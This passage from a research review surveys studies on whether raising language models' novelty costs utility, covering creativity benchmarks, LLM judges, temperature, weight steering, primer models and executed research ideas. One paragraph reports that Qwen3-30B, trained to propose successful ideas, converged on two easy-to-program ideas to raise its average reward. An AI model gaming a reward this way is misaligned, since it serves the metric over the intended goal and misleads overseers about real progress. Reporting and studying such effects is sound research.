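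A model passes the minimum for appropriateness if its average appropriateness over all 539 cues is clearly higher than that of random nouns. Under this threshold rule, the researchers then rank the passing models by novelty. Every model passed at every setting. The minimum is very low, because with so many cues even a small advantage over random words would be statistically clear. It also applies to a model's average, not each answer, so a model could pass while answering some cues with random words.

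The researchers also plotted each model's average novelty against its average appropriateness and drew the frontier. No model scored highest on both. Smaller models tended to score higher on novelty and lower on appropriateness than larger ones, though the study didn't establish why.

Some of this tradeoff follows from the formulas. Each word is an arrow of length 1 here, and a is the average cosine between the seven words and the cue.

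1. Placed end to end, the seven arrows reach a distance of 7a in the cue's direction, so the length of their sum is at least 7a.
2. The square of that length equals 7 plus twice the sum of the cosines for the 21 pairs of words.
3. The average cosine between pairs is therefore at least (49a² − 7) ÷ 42, or (7a² − 1) ÷ 6.
4. Novelty is 100 times one minus this average, so it can't exceed 100 × 7(1 − a²) ÷ 6.

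| Average cosine with the cue | Appropriateness | Upper limit on novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 115.5 |
| 0.3 | 130 | 106.2 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 87.5 |
| 0.7 | 170 | 59.5 |

On this test, very high appropriateness provably rules out very high novelty. A modest appropriateness requirement lowers the maximum possible novelty only slightly, but the maximum falls faster as the requirement rises. This limit applies to people as well as models, and the proof doesn't show how close real English words can come to it.

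The limit exists because both scores measure closeness in the same space. Words that all resemble one cue must also resemble each other to some extent. Most kinds of usefulness don't depend on that closeness. For example, a brick can be ground into red pigment whether or not the words "brick" and "pigment" have similar vectors.

The novelty rankings also depend on how the vectors are computed. Three methods ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.96, but a fourth produced a ranking that did not correlate significantly with the others.

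### Unusual wording that makes no sense in context

*Death of the Novel(ty)* relied on expert readers to judge whether writing makes sense. The researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction published in *The New Yorker* and had two open-source models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write passages from summaries of them. Three professional writers from a group of 26 read each passage closely and rated whether short expressions in it made sense by themselves, made sense in context, and were novel. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests.

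Across the study's 8,618 annotations, an expression whose word sequences were one standard deviation rarer had about twice the odds of being creative. The writers still rejected about 91% of the most unusual expressions, partly because creative expressions are rare in general. They marked only about 7% of the preselected expressions as novel. About a quarter of the creative expressions, however, had less unusual wording than average. One was "that's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words but impressed a reader with its foreshadowing.

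In the models' text, more unusual expressions were less likely to make sense in context, while the human text showed no such decline. Each additional standard deviation of unusualness multiplied the odds that an expression in OLMo-2's text made sense by about 0.62. If an ordinary expression had a 92% chance of making sense, one that was one standard deviation more unusual would have about an 88% chance in OLMo-2's text and about a 91% chance in OLMo's.

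This is evidence that novelty and utility are negatively correlated across expressions, but only in the models' writing. The human passages show that the correlation isn't inevitable. But the writers and their editors had already cut whatever didn't work, so the passages don't show that people can write unusual prose without risking nonsense. The models' passages weren't edited this way. A fairer comparison would use human first drafts, or let the models revise their drafts and select among them.

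In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, both now more than a year old, wrote five passages each. The odds of an expression being creative were about half as high for the models as for humans. One expression from GPT-5, "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", didn't fit its context. For both models, more unusual wording again tended to make less sense, but the sample was too small to distinguish this effect from chance.

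### Whether a good score on one test carries over to another

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines eight existing tests, which include finding uses for objects, writing short stories, mathematics and programming. It sorts 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity (how much a model varies its answers). One programming test forbids particular techniques, much as the exclusion constraints in the graph task forbid labels. It scores a program's quality by whether it works and its novelty by whether it differs from known human solutions.

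A model that did well on one quality measure usually did well on others, and the same was true of diversity measures. The novelty measures, however, correlated weakly and sometimes negatively with each other. Hou and colleagues explain that each measures novelty against something different, such as published text or known solutions. A single novelty score therefore leaves out much about how novel a model's output is.

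Across the 17 models, the published averages for quality and novelty over all the tests have a correlation of 0.88. Much of this comes from the large commercial and DeepSeek models, which score higher on both than the ten smaller models. Among the smaller models, the correlation is only 0.34. The mathematics test also gives credit for novelty only if the solution is correct, which links the two scores much as KOMBINE's rule does.

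The psychological tests have a similar problem, because a capable model may do well on both a creativity test and creative work even if the test doesn't measure creativity. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro and colleagues compared such tests with seven benchmarks of writing, varied output, combining ideas and proposing research. They calculated each correlation twice, the second time after removing the part of the benchmark score that general ability predicts. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects.

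The adjustment can be large. PACE, a test that scores chains of free associations, had earlier shown a correlation of 0.74 with a ranking of creative writing and 0.66 with general ability. General ability in turn has a correlation of 0.87 with the writing ranking. Combining these figures gives

(0.74 − 0.66 × 0.87) ÷ √(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.34,

less than half the original correlation. The figures come from different sets of models, so the result is only a rough guide.

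After the adjustment, the Remote Associates Test no longer significantly predicted creative writing. The Divergent Association Task predicted creative writing best. None of the tests predicted how varied a model's output would be, and none predicted all four kinds of creative work well.

Even for people, the evidence behind these tests is indirect. Meta-analyses have found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.22 between the Alternate Uses Task and reported creative achievements. The Divergent Association Task correlates with the Alternate Uses Task at 0.51 at best, so if it were related to achievement only through that task, its correlation with achievement would be at most about 0.11 (0.51 × 0.22). A model's high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that it can produce novel and useful work.

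### Language models as judges

Most of these benchmarks rely at least partly on language models for scoring. KOMBINE uses a panel of three language models to judge blends and inventions. The reliability of the panel's average ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, depending on the question. One researcher rated 60 answers without knowing which model wrote them, and agreed with the panel's majority on 66% of 150 judgments. Agreement was 75% on the 96 judgments where the panel was unanimous, which implies only about 50% on the other 54.

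The judging panel sometimes has to draw very fine distinctions. For photosynthesis and bread, it accepted Claude Opus 4.6's description of an activating agent that makes an inert substance "rise" into a structured, energy-rich product, although it is not obvious that anything in photosynthesis rises as dough does. It rejected Fable 5.1's description of a porous material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, because that description fits only bread.

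Restricting the ranking to unanimous judgments changed it little, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.945. Random errors are therefore a less serious concern, but the three judges could still share a bias. All three came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took the top three places. The researcher's check also left out the factual judgments that decide whether an association is valid, which Claude Haiku 4.5 made alone.

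Hou and colleagues tested their judges more systematically. They kept a measure only if human raters agreed with each other moderately well and the model agreed with them about as closely as another person would. But the raters were mostly computer scientists, and the samples were small.

Judging the novelty of research ideas is harder still. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced a set of 1,381 ideas that people had scored from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The language models it tested nearly always answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified an idea that people had scored 1. Their average error was about one point, only slightly better than the 1.2 points a judge would get by always answering 3 if all five scores were equally common. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also found that models mostly gave middle scores, though Gemini 3 Pro occasionally gave a 1 or a 5. Judges that avoid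 extreme scores are least informative about very novel ideas, where a tradeoff between novelty and utility should be easiest to see.

Models are also better at spotting novel expressions than ones that don't fit their context. *Death of the Novel(ty)* asked models to find the expressions that the writers had marked and scored the models by F1, which is 100 if a model finds every marked expression and no others. Given a few examples, GPT-5 scored about 41 for novel expressions and 14 for ones that didn't fit. Random guessing scored about 10 and 2.

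This difference could hide a tradeoff. A judge that notices a striking phrase but misses that it makes no sense will give it high marks for both novelty and utility. Random scoring errors also weaken correlations. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.6 would appear as about −0.3.

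## Attempts to raise a model's novelty without losing utility

Researchers test whether raising a model's novelty lowers its utility, or the reverse, by changing one thing, such as a setting, a prompt or the training, and scoring the output before and after. Benchmarks mostly compare different models, so they can't show the effect of such a change on a single model. In these experiments, utility often fell as novelty rose, but some interventions raised both.

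An intervention can move a model beyond its existing frontier between novelty and utility even if utility falls. Suppose a model's stories average 0.40 for novelty and 0.70 for utility, and a new prompt changes these scores to 0.50 and 0.60. Judging the prompt requires a comparison with what the model could already do. If making its word choices more random would also have given 0.50 and 0.60, the prompt only moved the model along its frontier. If more randomness would have given 0.50 and 0.50, the prompt moved the model beyond that frontier. Now suppose that extra training raises both of the original scores, to 0.50 and 0.75. This gain may only mean that the model started below its frontier and that better settings would have done as well.

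### Temperature

The simplest way to make a model's word choices more random is to increase its temperature. At a temperature of t, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

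People often call temperature the "creativity parameter". Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving a Llama 2 model the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories. They judged novelty by comparing each story with the one the model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

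For each unit increase in temperature, novelty rose by about 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and coherence, meaning how easy the stories were to follow, fell by about 0.24 points. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest therefore raised novelty by about 0.6 points and lowered coherence by about 0.5. There was no clear change in how well the sentences connected or how typical the stories were. The estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the per-unit effect on novelty runs from about 0.04 to 0.58, and the raters agreed only moderately.

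A later study, *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), found no discernible correlation between temperature and convergent creativity, the part of creativity that concerns solving the task. How much a higher temperature harms utility may depend on the size of the increase. Padmakumar and colleagues varied the temperature of the model OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2. The share of word sequences absent from its training data rose throughout this range, but beyond a certain point the quality of the text dropped sharply. The score combining the two therefore rose at first and then fell, and the best temperature differed from task to task.

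### Larger models, more training and different prompts

Padmakumar and colleagues ran the temperature test as part of a broader comparison. They used the OLMo and Pythia models because their training data is public, so software can check whether a model's word sequences occur in it. The models completed children's stories, wrote single lines of poetry from instructions, and solved practical problems with everyday objects. Each model answered 250 prompts per task, once each, and GPT-4o rated the quality of the answers.

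The next table gives the change in quality, then the change in the share of unseen six-word sequences, with both scores out of 100.

| What changed | Stories | Poetry | Practical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo from 1 to 7 billion parameters | +15.2, −1.2 | −0.6, +4.2 | +18.0, +0.8 |
| Pythia from 6.9 to 12 billion parameters | −5.1, +1.0 | +0.9, +4.5 | +3.3, +0.3 |
| OLMo-7B with post-training | +8.6, +6.1 | +22.3, +29.7 | +16.2, +3.4 |
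| OLMo-7B with more novel examples in the prompt | +1.2, −0.3 | +1.5, +4.5 | +2.2, +1.3 |
| Post-trained OLMo-7B, asked for novelty | −7.2, +1.4 | −2.6, +3.0 | −7.2, −0.7 |
| Post-trained OLMo-7B, told not to reuse its ideas | −11.4, +5.0 | −2.6, +3.3 | −6.5, −0.1 |

Post-training (further training on instructions and preferred answers) was the only change that raised both scores on every task. Its effect on poetry was very large, probably because the poetry task closely resembles the instructions used in post-training. But the comparison involves only one pair of models, so other kinds of post-training might work differently.

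Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that larger models also shift the frontier outward, but the evidence is more mixed. A larger model did better on both scores in three of the six comparisons, and in the other three it gained on one score and lost on the other. Some of the losses were tiny and the gains in quality were sometimes large, so the larger OLMo model looks better overall. But they compared the sizes at only one temperature. To show that the frontier moved, they would need to vary the temperature of both models and compare the whole curves.

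They also conclude that prompting mostly trades quality for unseen wording. This is true of asking for novelty and of forbidding the model to reuse its ideas, though on the practical problems both methods lowered both scores. But putting more novel examples in the prompt raised quality on all three tasks and unseen wording on two. The gains were small, but they came with almost no trade-off. This may be because examples show the model what good, unusual work looks like, which an instruction to be novel doesn't do.

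The researchers also compared the models' output with the reference answers in each collection, and they report that models write less novel text than people. However, the story references don't show how novel people's writing is, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

The result on model size is compatible with the graph experiment, where Schapiro and colleagues found that more constraints made answers less novel at every model size. Padmakumar and colleagues kept the requirements the same, so they did not measure how much novelty a model loses as the requirements grow. The models also differed greatly, since the smallest OLMo model had about ten times as many parameters as the largest graph model and had trained on ordinary text instead of random codes.

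### Banning the obvious technique

*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced denial prompting, which forbids a model to reuse its ideas, for computer programs. GPT-4 first solves a problem without restrictions. It then identifies the techniques in its program, such as a "for" loop, and the researchers ban one of them. GPT-4 solves the problem again, and the process repeats for up to five bans.

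Lu and colleagues used 199 easy problems from the programming website Codeforces, with 30 correct human solutions to each. A program counts as useful if it passes the tests and obeys the bans. Its novelty is the share of its techniques that appear in none of the human solutions. The last column below shows the average novelty of the useful programs, calculated from the published figures by dividing the combined score by the share of programs that are useful.

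| Bans | Useful programs | Novelty of all programs | Combined score | Novelty of useful programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 6% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | – |
| 5 | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% | – |

Lu and colleagues see a tradeoff between novelty and correctness, and there clearly was one for a single attempt. But the working programs became more novel with each ban, so someone who could run the model many times and test the results might prefer two bans to none. The last column is based on few programs, about 32 without bans and three with three bans. Part of the increase is also automatic, because removing a common technique raises a program's novelty without adding anything new. If one of a program's three techniques is new, its novelty is 1/3, and removing a common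 one raises that to 1/2.

The loss of utility may be due more to GPT-4's limited skill than to the nature of programming. The researchers used a version from late 2023 that solved only 16% of these easy problems even without bans. A better programmer would have more alternatives when it can't use a loop.

The researchers also tried four ways to improve models' reasoning. Tree search, which explores many partial programs before choosing one, increased novelty but hardly changed the combined score. Planning and self-correction made programs more accurate but sometimes less novel. None of the methods raised both scores.

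### Steering a model's weights

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights rather than its prompt, without any training. They run the model on prompts that invite creativity, such as "Surprise me", and on others that don't, such as "Be precise". For each set of prompts, they score every weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives at each token, then adding up the results. For example, a weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of 4 adds 2 to its score for that token. They then enlarge the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others.

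The researchers applied this to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and had people rate the results. Raters scored the steered models' suggested uses for everyday objects an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher for originality and 0.43 higher for surprise, but lower for utility. One steered model proposed turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found this more original but less useful than an unsteered model's suggestion of using a book as a planter.

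Schapiro and colleagues call the loss of utility a predictable consequence of a tradeoff that existed before steering. Among the unsteered models' suggestions, utility correlated at −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. As with human ideas, raters usually found the more novel suggestions less useful, but this doesn't rule out a method for finding suggestions that are both novel and useful.

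To check whether steering had improved the frontier, the researchers calculated the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of artifacts matches or beats. With two scores, novelty and utility, the hypervolume is an area. Each artifact covers a rectangle from zero up to its scores, and overlaps count once. For the canteen's soups, the area has four strips.

1. Up to a novelty of 0.10, plain tomato sets the height: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095.
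2. From 0.10 to 0.35, tomato and peach does: 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.200.
3. From 0.35 to 0.60, beetroot and coffee does: 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125.
4. From 0.60 to 1.00, pine needle does: 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.080.

The total is 0.50. Cabbage and banana adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside the one for beetroot and coffee. A new soup with a novelty of 0.70 and a utility of 0.60 would beat beetroot and coffee on both scores and raise the total to 0.565, an increase of 13%. A soup with a novelty of 0.80 and a utility of 0.40 would raise it by 8% without beating any existing soup, because it fills a gap. A larger hypervolume therefore means that the set offers something new, even if some of its artifacts have not improved.

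*CreativityNeuro* used three scores, originality, surprise and utility, so the hypervolume was a three-dimensional volume. It was 15.2% larger with steering, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). A difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time even if steering had no effect.

The choice of scores also favours steering, because two of the three concern novelty. If a single suggestion gains 10% in both originality and surprise but loses 10% in utility, its volume rises by about 9% (1.1 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 1.089). With originality and utility alone, its volume would fall by 1% (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). The 15.2% is therefore weak evidence that steering moved the models beyond their frontier.

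Steering also lowered the models' accuracy on a general knowledge exam by about 3 percentage points. The researchers tried to prevent this by not changing any weights that mattered for the exam, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They suggest that the same weights serve both divergent thinking and factual knowledge, though they say how they identified important weights may be responsible.

### A separate model that suggests an approach

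*Creative Priming* leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write it a short piece of advice, called a primer. The researchers do this because training usually rewards successful answers, which makes a model more likely to repeat them, and an answer it keeps repeating is no longer novel.

For example, one prompt is about what a time traveller notices first in a new era. The advice in the primer is to focus on a single object that shouldn't exist in that era. With the primer, the answering model describes an obsidian tablet with strands of an impossible metal in its cracks, whereas without it the model describes a shimmering sky and floating platforms.

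The primer model earns a reward when its advice leads to answers that are good, unlike the answering model's usual ones, and different from each other. The researchers compared this with two methods, DGRPO and DARLING, that train the answering model directly for the same three properties. Each system gave 64 answers to each of 100 prompts. In the table, novelty is the distance to the nearest of the original model's answers, and variety is the average distance between a system's own answers. The last column counts the different answers left after removing those with low quality or novelty.

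| System | Quality | Novelty | Variety | Different good and novel answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 0 | 12.3 | – |
| Untrained primer model | 91.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Trained primer model | 85.7 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 22.8 |

The trained primer model produced the most answers that were good, novel and different from each other, but its average quality was about five points below the original model's. DARLING was about as novel and had slightly higher average quality, so the primer model's main advantage over it was variety. DGRPO matched that variety but lost much more quality, so the amount of quality lost in raising novelty clearly depends on the method.

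Even an untrained primer model increased variety with no measurable loss of quality. Its gain in novelty is harder to interpret, because the original model scores zero by definition, even though a second batch of its answers would also have differed somewhat from the first.

The researchers also pooled every system's answers to each prompt and picked out those that no other answer beat on both quality and novelty. On average, 45% of these answers came from the trained primer model, 32% from DGRPO and 23% from DARLING. When DGRPO compared 64 answers per prompt during training instead of 8, its novelty rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but its quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1.

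The advice also worked for models not used in the training. Primers raised the number of different answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in 64 attempts from about 3 to about 28, and its quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. A model that repeats itself as much as Sonnet did without primers is probably well below its frontier, which would explain how variety and quality could both rise.

The quality scores need some caution, because a language model assigned them and "surprise" was one of the seven to nine things it rated. If these counted equally, surprise made up between a ninth and a seventh of the score. A more novel answer could therefore get a higher quality score just for being novel, which would hide part of any tradeoff between novelty and quality.

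### Combining products and searching for recipes

Another way to encourage novelty is to make the model combine things that don't normally go together. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tried this with 140 people and seven language models in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. In half of the tasks, they asked for a new product feature inspired by something chosen at random. A toothbrush, for instance, might inspire a mattress with very fine bristles that brush away dead skin during sleep. In the other half, they asked for a feature that would meet a need no product serves.

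About a thousand other people rated the ideas. Random inspiration made people's ideas more original but had no overall effect on the models, whose ideas were more original to begin with. More distant sources led to more original ideas from both people and models, and the highest-rated models benefited only from the more distant half of the pairings.

Liu and colleagues also report that random inspiration can move originality and the other ratings, which included feasibility and utility, in opposite directions. But they compared it with an instruction that explicitly asked for something people need, which may have raised utility, so a gap between the two doesn't show that random inspiration lowered it. Adding a third group with no special instruction would show whether it did.

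Two studies of recipes suggest that neither asking for novelty nor searching for a long time is enough. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) found that asking for novel or creative recipes did not consistently produce recipes further from existing ones than asking for traditional recipes did. The choice of model mattered much more than the wording of the request.

*Recipes for Creativity* (2026) tested a search in which one language model repeatedly writes recipes and another scores them. The final creativity scores were 3.92 after 5 rounds, 3.84 after 15 and 3.93 after 30, so further rounds made practically no difference. Removing the repeated search lowered the score that guided the selection from 4.71 to 4.00, but the final creativity score stayed at about 4.1.

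Repeated search thus seems to have improved one quality of the recipes without making them less creative. But part of the improvement may not be real. If the judge's scores contain random errors, the highest-scoring recipe will tend to be one that was scored too high. The judge also wasn't assessing creativity, so a competent but ordinary recipe could win round after round.

### Human judges and other measures of novelty

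A change that raises novelty on one measure may not raise it on another. Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training increased the share of unseen word sequences, while an earlier study using the Creativity Index, which also counts unseen sequences, found a decrease. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they compared the text with the model's own training data, while the earlier study compared it with a large sample of the internet. If so, a post-trained model may copy less from its training data while sounding more like the rest of the internet. Neither study measured whether the ideas were new.

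*CreativityNeuro* gives a similar warning about psychological tests. It compares its method, which changes a model's weights, with activation steering, which adjusts the signals inside the model while it writes. The two methods practically tied on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for unrelated words, bringing the models to the 94th percentile of human scores on average. But when people rated longer answers to other tasks, only changing the weights reliably made the answers more original, so a good score on the word test was a poor guide to whether people would find the model's ideas original.

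*Creative Priming* guards against a narrower version of this problem by measuring novelty with one embedding model during training and a different one in the final test. The primer model therefore can't have succeeded merely by exploiting quirks of the first embedding model. But both embedding models measure distance between texts, and could miss the same kinds of novelty.

GPT-4o's quality ratings, used to measure utility in the OLMo and Pythia study, correlated with people's ratings at 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task. Averaging over 250 prompts removes much of the random error, so a 22-point gain from post-training is unlikely to be due to chance. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that affects all the ratings. If GPT-4o's ratings favor the polished style that post-training tends to produce, that accounts for some of the gain, and a gain of one or two points from better examples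 could come from such a preference alone.

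## Research ideas carried out and theorems proved

When a person or a language model rates how useful an idea is, the rating is a prediction of how well it would work. Researchers can test this prediction by carrying out the idea and measuring the result. In mathematics, they can check whether a proof is correct.

### Research proposals by people and by Claude

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) is the best-known comparison of human and AI research ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals, with 24 doing both. Every proposal described a new prompting method, or way to instruct a language model, for one of seven topics such as coding or reducing bias.

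The AI proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the model read summaries of related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Software then removed near-duplicates, leaving only about 200. Claude ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and the top-ranked ones made up a group of 49. For a second group of 49, Chenglei Si picked the best AI proposals by hand, and 17 proposals were in both groups.

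A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI's writing. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right only half the time. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Researchers' ideas | AI ideas ranked by Claude | AI ideas picked by Si |
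|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Reviewers rated both groups of AI ideas significantly more novel than the researchers' ideas. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were small enough to be due to chance. Novelty had a correlation of −0.07 with feasibility and +0.36 with expected effectiveness, so they saw little conflict between novelty and utility.

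The researchers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Most came up with their submitted idea during the ten days they had for the task, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

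### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from Claude. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

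| Score | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas dropped significantly more than the researchers' ideas on all four scores. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, these final differences could be due to chance.

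The reviewers' comments suggest why the AI ideas fell so far. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it did. The papers' reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some of the AI's plans were also unrealistic. One called for data that doesn't exist. Six called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

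Some of the drop may be due to which ideas the researchers happened to receive. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas led by only 0.4 to 0.5 points in expected effectiveness, but among the ideas that researchers carried out, the lead was 1.2 points. Because these ratings are unreliable, a group of ideas with unusually high scores will tend to score lower the next time. Measured from the full study's averages, effectiveness scores for the AI ideas still fell substantially more than scores for the researchers' ideas, by about 1.0 to 1.1 points instead of 1.8.

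Expected effectiveness poorly predicted how well an idea worked. Its correlation with effectiveness after the experiments was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the researchers' ideas. The groups were small, so both figures are rough, but they give reason to distrust studies that measure the utility of research ideas only by opinion.

The final scores don't fit well with Schapiro and colleagues' suggestion that a novelty-utility tradeoff explains the gap between proposed and executed ideas. A tradeoff should have left the AI ideas more novel and less effective than the researchers' ideas, but the AI ideas lost their lead in novelty as well. Reviewers in the second study had a larger set of existing work to compare ideas against, since they could count papers published up to December 2024, but the same was true for the researchers' ideas, which lost almost no novelty. The AI proposals may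 have sounded more novel than they were, or disappointing results may have made reviewers less generous on every score.

### Letting software test the ideas

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and having people test ideas is slow. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which newer language models propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments. The two tasks were to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

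The system generated ideas in rounds. At first, about half of each new batch were variations on earlier successes, and the rest had to be completely different from earlier ideas. Within ten rounds, the best idea for the first task had raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. For the second task, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but human experts had cut it to 2.1 minutes.

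These results show that AI ideas can work well when a system tests many of them and keeps the best, but not that the best ideas were very novel. The winning idea for the first task removed two parts of a standard algorithm and tuned its settings. Some of the other ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the system didn't search the literature. In Boden's terms, such ideas may have been new to the model but not to history.

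Si and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that got better results. In the mathematics task, the average accuracy rose from 25% to 34%, but the best result in each round did not improve. In the speed task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end. An idea that failed to run scored zero, so the model could raise its average by proposing ideas that were easy to program. The training raised average utility but reduced variety, which gave the model fewer chances to find something new.

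### Ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

Instead of asking a model to be novel, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, search for research directions that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing a model. They then trained two small models on these blocks:

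- The first learned which blocks occur together in papers. It scores a combination's coherence, or how much it resembles a real research project.
- The second learned which blocks occur together in the work of individual researchers. It scores a combination's availability, or how close it is to what some group of researchers already does.

After putting both scores on a common scale, they rank combinations by

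F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

where unavailability is the negative of availability and β runs from 0 to 1. Coherence stands in for utility and unavailability for novelty, so β sets how much novelty counts.

To test the formula, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything using papers published before 2025 and ranked all 1.14 million combinations of three blocks. They then checked which of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025.

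| Weight on unavailability (β) | Combinations found in 2025 papers | Of these, never combined before | Share never combined before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 | 8.8% |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 | 51.6% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | – |

A random choice of 10,000 combinations would have found about 21, including 12 that nobody had made before. Giving unavailability some weight produced more new combinations but lowered the total. Giving it too much weight reduced both numbers.

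The apparent tradeoff in the figures comes from a test that is biased against the most unusual ideas. By definition, researchers are unlikely to write papers about combinations that are unavailable to them, so a combination missing from the 2025 papers may be a bad idea or a good one that nobody has had yet.

A small rating study avoids this problem. Ten people with postgraduate degrees reviewed ten ideas from each of four sources. The ideas chosen by the formula tied with those of Claude Opus 4.7 for overall quality, and had the highest average scores for novelty and feasibility. But each idea had only one reviewer, and a company that develops research tools and was co-founded by two of the study's authors paid for the work.

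Software then ran preliminary experiments on the same ideas, and GPT-5.5 compared the resulting reports. On average, reports on ideas from the formula ranked at the 63rd percentile, those on ideas from Claude at the 57th, and those on random combinations at the 30th. The random combinations were the most varied, so variety without coherence was of little use.

Analogies are another way to reach unusual ideas. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) have a language model describe how the parts of a problem relate to each other, find another field with the same relations, and look there for a solution. One of the problems was predicting the properties of oligonucleotides, short strands of DNA or RNA that can serve as drugs.

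1. The effect of a short pattern in the strand depends on where in the strand it lies.
2. In chess, the value of a piece depends on which square it stands on.
3. Chess programs use tables that give a piece's value on each square, and adjust these values as the game moves from the opening to the endgame.
4. The proposed solution is a similar table for patterns in the strand, which adjusts their values between the ends and the middle.

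Adding this table to a simple prediction method improved its results on five of six datasets when the researchers split the data at random, and on all six when they split it another way.

People judged the analogy-based solution more novel 78% of the time when comparing it with solutions that a model had found by searching other fields without an explicit analogy. They considered the analogy-based solutions reasonable 67% of the time. Shen and colleagues carried out one promising solution for each of four biomedical problems, and each matched or beat an existing method on at least one measure. These results show that an idea from a distant field can work, but not how often, because the researchers chose which solutions to try. A model may also need help to find distant analogies, since *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to draw their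 analogies from a narrow range of fields.

### Surprising papers and missing failures

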